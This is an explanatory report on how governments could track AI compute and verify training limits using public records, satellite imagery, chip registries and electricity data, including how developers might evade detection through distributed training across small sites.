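A government that wants a year or two to prepare for a much more capable model needs a rough idea of which companies could train one. It can tolerate an estimate that is off by a factor of two, which at the current growth rate is an error of about seven months. For example, Epoch AI could show that Huawei's Horinger campus was far behind the largest American site, even though its estimate of the campus's capacity spanned a factor of four.

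Ranking companies requires better data. In early December 2026, the second- to fifth-largest sites in Epoch AI's database had between 769,000 and 1,019,000 H100 equivalents, too close to rank with confidence. A site's tenant can also matter more than its size, as when Anthropic took over all of Colossus 1, so officials would need to track leases and cloud contracts as well as construction.

### Checking what companies report

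Outsiders can check claims about visible features of a known site fairly well. After the dispute over gas turbines at Colossus 1, the local health department permitted 15 of them. The Federation of American Scientists counted 12 in an October 2025 satellite image and concluded that xAI was keeping to the limit. This check needed an exact count, which was possible because turbines are large and stand outdoors.

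A company's total computing capacity is harder to check. An analyst whose estimate is accurate to within a factor of 1.4 would usually notice if a company reported only half its capacity, but not if it left out a fifth.

Claims about training compute are even harder to verify. A site's capacity limits how much compute a company could have used there, so an analyst can show that a claimed training run was too large to have happened there. But a law that applies above a certain amount of compute gives companies a reason to understate their runs. Analysts can't detect this from public records, because a company could always have used less compute than its hardware allowed.

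### Verifying an international agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to restrict AI training. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also prohibit clusters larger than 16 H100 equivalents (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

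Existing laws use higher thresholds, as Rahman (2026) explains in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* The table gives the size of site that could reach each threshold in 100 days at 35% utilization. It assumes 1.39 kW of IT power per H100, the same as at Colossus 1.

| Threshold | Where it applies | H100s needed | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | 16,700 | 23 MW |
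| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | 1,670 | 2.3 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Proposed ban | 167 | 0.23 MW |

A site estimated at 100 MW of IT power could pass California's threshold even if its true power were only a quarter of that. Public records are therefore accurate enough to identify which companies the law might cover. Breaking the proposed ban, however, would take less than a five-thousandth of Colossus 2's power, far less than any site has in the databases analysts use to track frontier AI.

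### Why large sites are hard to hide

A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips uses over 100 kW, while racks in other data centers commonly use 10 kW, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. AI data centers therefore need a lot of outdoor cooling equipment for their size.

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a facility with 10,000 H100 equivalents would fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters but would need about 10 MW of cooling. Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of cooling towers beside a small building would be conspicuous.

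A gigawatt campus needs thousands of construction workers and either high-voltage transmission lines or its own power plant. Workers, suppliers and local officials all learn about the project, and any of them could reveal it. Governments can also photograph the site from space without the host country's permission, which makes satellites especially useful when countries don't trust each other.

The evidence that satellites can find data centers above 10 MW is fairly thin. Koopmanschap and Barten rely mainly on an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer, which recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed four smaller ones. But recognizing a data center in a chosen image is much easier than searching a whole country. If a country had a million large buildings and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have 10,000 false leads.

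Epoch AI usually starts from written sources, so its work is good evidence that outsiders can measure a known site but weaker evidence that they could find a secret one.

Press coverage has sometimes confused sites missing from a database with hidden sites. Epoch AI's map covered 15% of the world's AI compute in November 2025. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported this figure correctly, but TechSpot reported it as the share in hidden sites.

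### Tracking chips instead of data centers

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that an international agreement should mainly track chips. They calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centers worldwide already exceed 10 MW, so power use wouldn't make a cluster of that size stand out. Yet in 100 days at 35% utilization, it could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the estimated training compute of GPT-4.

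The figure of 500 data centers is a rough estimate from a 2023 study, which gave a range of 335 to 1,325, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Companies have built many more since then, which strengthens the argument.

Scher and Thiergart also point out that chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. When they wrote, more than 80% of data center electricity went to work other than AI, so inspectors who visited every large data center would waste most of their time. Some data centers also run classified government networks, which few countries would open to foreign inspectors. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips, so inspectors could count new chips there before they spread around the world.

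But counting new chips doesn't locate those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to a particular owner. They attribute another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect about a million chips could remain unaccounted for even after further tracing.

If each of those chips were as fast as an H100, they could perform about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, 12 times the estimate for Grok 4. They are probably spread among many owners, and nobody has shown that any of them are part of a secret project. Still, the chips missing from the count could supply far more compute than the proposed treaty would allow for a single run.

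Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centers. They think monitoring data centers alone might be enough for domestic regulation, where companies are less likely than a foreign government to run a secret program.

### Training spread over many small sites

Distributed training lets computers in different places train one model while exchanging data much less often than chips in a single building do. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, studied whether a developer could exceed the legal thresholds using only sites too small to require monitoring under the draft treaty. The hardware would cost an estimated $1.6 million for 10²⁴ FLOP, $31 million for 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶.

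The cost rises steeply because splitting a run over more sites wastes more of the work. Rahman's simulator estimates the result as

useful compute = operations performed × efficiency of distributed training × quality factor

The efficiency term covers losses such as the sites' copies of the model diverging between exchanges. The quality factor is below one when the model is too small for the amount of training it receives, which tends to happen because a small site has little memory. At the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold, the quality loss is about 2%. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the model would be only as good as one from a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in an ordinary data center.

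Distributed training is a serious problem for the proposed ban, but a much smaller one for current laws. Rahman assumes a developer could train for about two years, because the treaty would slow progress in chips and methods. Under today's conditions, the same formula gives about 4.5 months, because a run started later with better technology would overtake a longer one. A developer with 4.5 months would need more than five times as many chips for the same training run, before counting the extra losses from using more sites.

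Developers also have little reason to go to such lengths today. The EU and California laws require measures such as safety testing and incident reports but don't ban large models, and a company that sells a frontier model can hardly keep it secret. Rahman accepts that the extra cost is currently "economically unpalatable" but thinks stricter rules could change that.

The estimates for the largest runs are also the least certain. The largest published run that used these methods, Covenant-72B, took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about half the lowest threshold and a two-hundredth of the highest.

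*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing." Governing it would therefore require control over all distributed computing, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best. Rahman's results don't support such a broad conclusion, because large runs would still need thousands of expensive chips that governments could track.

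Rahman recommends chip registries, whistleblower programs, inspections, and registration rules that count a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Rahman is less hopeful about monitoring internet traffic.

### What electricity data can add

Utilities already measure most of the electricity their customers use. Two papers from the fall of 2026 propose using electricity data, one to check known AI data centers and the other to find unknown ones.

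#### Detecting training at a known site

Chips that train a model together alternate between calculating and exchanging results, roughly once a second, so their power use rises and falls with this cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes detecting this rhythm with a meter that the operator doesn't control. Answering users' questions shouldn't normally produce such a steady rhythm, because requests start and finish at different times.

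The rhythm drifts when chips slow down or overheat, so a test that looks for one fixed frequency loses track of it. Kimpson and colleagues instead divide a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measure how strongly each frequency stands out in each piece. They then find the sequence of frequencies with the highest score:

score = (total signal strength along the sequence − penalty for changes in frequency) ÷ number of pieces

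A slowly drifting training rhythm gets a high score because it stands out in piece after piece. Random fluctuations don't line up this way.

On simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of training runs whose operators weren't trying to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Moderate drift reduced a fixed-frequency test's detection rate from 98% to 23%.

A 1% false-alarm rate in each five-minute period would still mean about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combine the results over a whole day, which reduces the rate to roughly one false alarm per thousand site-days. They tested eight ways of disguising training from the detector. The most successful escaped detection in 13% of day-long runs, but in a small experiment it nearly doubled the compute needed to train an equally good model.

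The paper gives no minimum size for a detectable site because detection depends mainly on how much of a facility's changing load comes from training. Training made up 90% of the computing load in most of the simulations, but the method also worked when the share was 20%.

Nobody has yet tested this method with a meter at a real AI data center. Other regular work, such as processing large batches of requests, could trigger an alarm. The method also doesn't measure the size of a run, so an inspector couldn't use it alone to enforce a FLOP threshold.

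#### Finding small sites through the grid

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) responds to Rahman by studying whether grid data could reveal sites too small for satellites to find. With cooling, 16 H100s would draw about 26 kW day and night, as much as about 20 households. That would be very unusual for a home, but about 943,000 of America's 5.9 million commercial buildings draw more than 25 kW on average.

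Most of these buildings use much less power at night than during the day. In a sample of 796 metered buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six typically had an average load above 90% of their monthly peak. Parshall concludes that a utility could almost always identify a 16-chip site that has its own meter. Satellite detection becomes reliable at 10 MW, nearly 400 times the size of such a site.

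Other small sites wouldn't stand out in the data, so inspectors would have to visit buildings. For a 95% chance of finding at least one site, the number of random visits is roughly

inspections ≈ 3 × possible locations ÷ hidden sites

Parshall estimates 235,000 possible locations and says a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 130 small sites. The formula gives about 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year for two years. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 13 sites, so inspectors would need to make about 24,000 visits a year. These figures assume that an inspector always recognizes a hidden site.

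The number of sites needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is very uncertain. Rahman's simulator gave about 4,700, but Parshall modified it, using different assumptions about hardware and connections, and got 130 to 300. Fewer sites would make such a run cheaper and harder for inspectors to find.

Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. BC Hydro, a Canadian utility, compared readings from local power lines with customers' meters to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that their sites used 20 to 40 kW each, and BC Hydro reduced the thefts by more than 80%. But stolen electricity is easier to find than electricity a customer pays for, because it leaves a gap between the two sets of readings.

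Parshall assumes that inspectors can trust the grid data and leaves out sites that generate their own power. The method therefore suits domestic rules better than a treaty, since a government that broke a treaty might also falsify its electricity data. Privacy is another obstacle. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers with high consumption, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, sued.

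Utilities could start looking for unusually steady customers with data they already collect, but checking for training would require new equipment. Kimpson and colleagues' method needs at least two readings a second, while most American commercial meters record every 15 minutes or every hour.

### Public records among the other tools

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into preventing people from using monitored chips to break the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. Building permits, sales records and company documents can help find undeclared chips, as can whistleblowers, satellites and power data. Koopmanschap and Barten also sort the measures in eight earlier proposals into categories, none of them specific to permits or company accounts.

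They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the amount of compute needed for a dangerous model falls, because smaller sites have fewer employees and leave fewer documents. They think most facilities with at least 10,000 H100e are detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, but they can't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e that someone is deliberately hiding.

Public records would probably be most useful when an agreement begins and each country declares its data centers. Inspectors could compare the declarations with permits, leases and images they had already collected, and ask about any undeclared site. Records from before the negotiations would be especially valuable because nobody wrote them with the agreement in mind.

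### Records made for other purposes

Companies apply for air permits because of pollution laws and disclose leases because of accounting rules. These laws and rules can change, or a company can change its plans, as Oracle did at Project Jupiter, without anyone considering the effect on compute estimates.

If governments start acting on these records, a company that expects a filing to bring inspectors has a reason to disclose less in it, and can often do so legally. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

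Local records already vary a lot in how they describe data centers. Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building an AI data center in your town* notes that documents may use terms such as "data processing" or "technology campus," and stresses that this doesn't mean anyone is hiding something. A simple search for "data center" would miss those documents.

Most sites in Epoch AI's database belong to companies that wanted investors and customers to know about them, so the past accuracy of site estimates is a poor guide to how well they would work against someone trying to deceive inspectors. The most reliable signals in that case would be physical features that are expensive to change, such as the cooling for a gigawatt of chips, and documents that carry legal penalties for false statements, such as company accounts.

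### Rules that would make the records more reliable

Governments could require companies to report the information directly. In November 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed an annual survey of data centers with at least 1 MW of capacity. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that about 1,400 respondents would have to file and that the public can comment until January 26, 2027. The survey would begin in 2027 and also cover campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, according to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒.

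Official estimates of data center electricity use currently depend on models. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) calculates this use from equipment shipments, typical consumption per device and simulations of cooling. It projects that data centers will use between 9.5% and 15.3% of American electricity in 2030. A survey would give forecasters a measured starting point, although use in 2030 would still be uncertain.

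An annual survey would be too slow for early warning, but it could greatly improve estimates made from satellite images. Analysts could compare their estimates with measured consumption at hundreds of sites instead of a handful. The EIA would have to share data on individual sites, at least with approved researchers, and companies may object that the data would reveal trade secrets.

That objection helped stop an emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners that the EIA began in early 2024. An industry group and the mining company Riot sued, citing the cost of complying and the risk to confidential information. A federal judge temporarily blocked the survey, and the EIA agreed to destroy the data it had received. The new proposal is going through the ordinary comment process, so it should be harder to challenge on procedural grounds.

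Governments can also collect data from utilities, which have less reason than data center owners to hide a facility's size. 商傳媒 reports that federal regulators have approved a requirement that utilities, including those in PJM's territory, report customers of 50 MW or more to a large-load register. It also reports that Congress passed a bill on December 1 that would require the EIA to add computing sites to an existing survey.

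#### Duplicate power requests

A register could also reduce double counting if it included projects still waiting for a grid connection. Texas's Senate Bill 6 covers only requests within the state. A national rule could give each project one number to use with every utility, so that regulators could count a data center once even if its developer applied in five states.

Developers would probably object that competitors and landowners could learn their plans. Regulators could keep the applications confidential and publish only the corrected total, which is enough for a national forecast. The total would still include projects that developers never build.

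#### Reports on computing clusters

The United States briefly had a reporting requirement aimed directly at AI. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, as Rahman recounts. Companies also had to report the location and total capacity of any cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports, but it had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

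The cluster threshold equals about 50,500 H100s running at 8-bit precision, which would need roughly 70 MW of IT power. Outsiders can already find many data centers of that size. The government would have learned from the reports who owned the clusters and how fast they were, but the reports would not have covered the smaller sites that outsiders have the most trouble finding. Scher and Thiergart wanted a lower threshold and measures such as inspections to check the reports' accuracy.

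A lower threshold would increase the cost, because many more companies and universities would have to file. Critics also objected that the order relied on the Defense Production Act, which they considered unsuitable for routine reporting. Companies often treat the number and arrangement of their chips as trade secrets, and a government list of those details would be an attractive target for spies. Publishing the locations of the largest sites would add little risk, since most are already public, but details of their chips and security would need much stronger protection.
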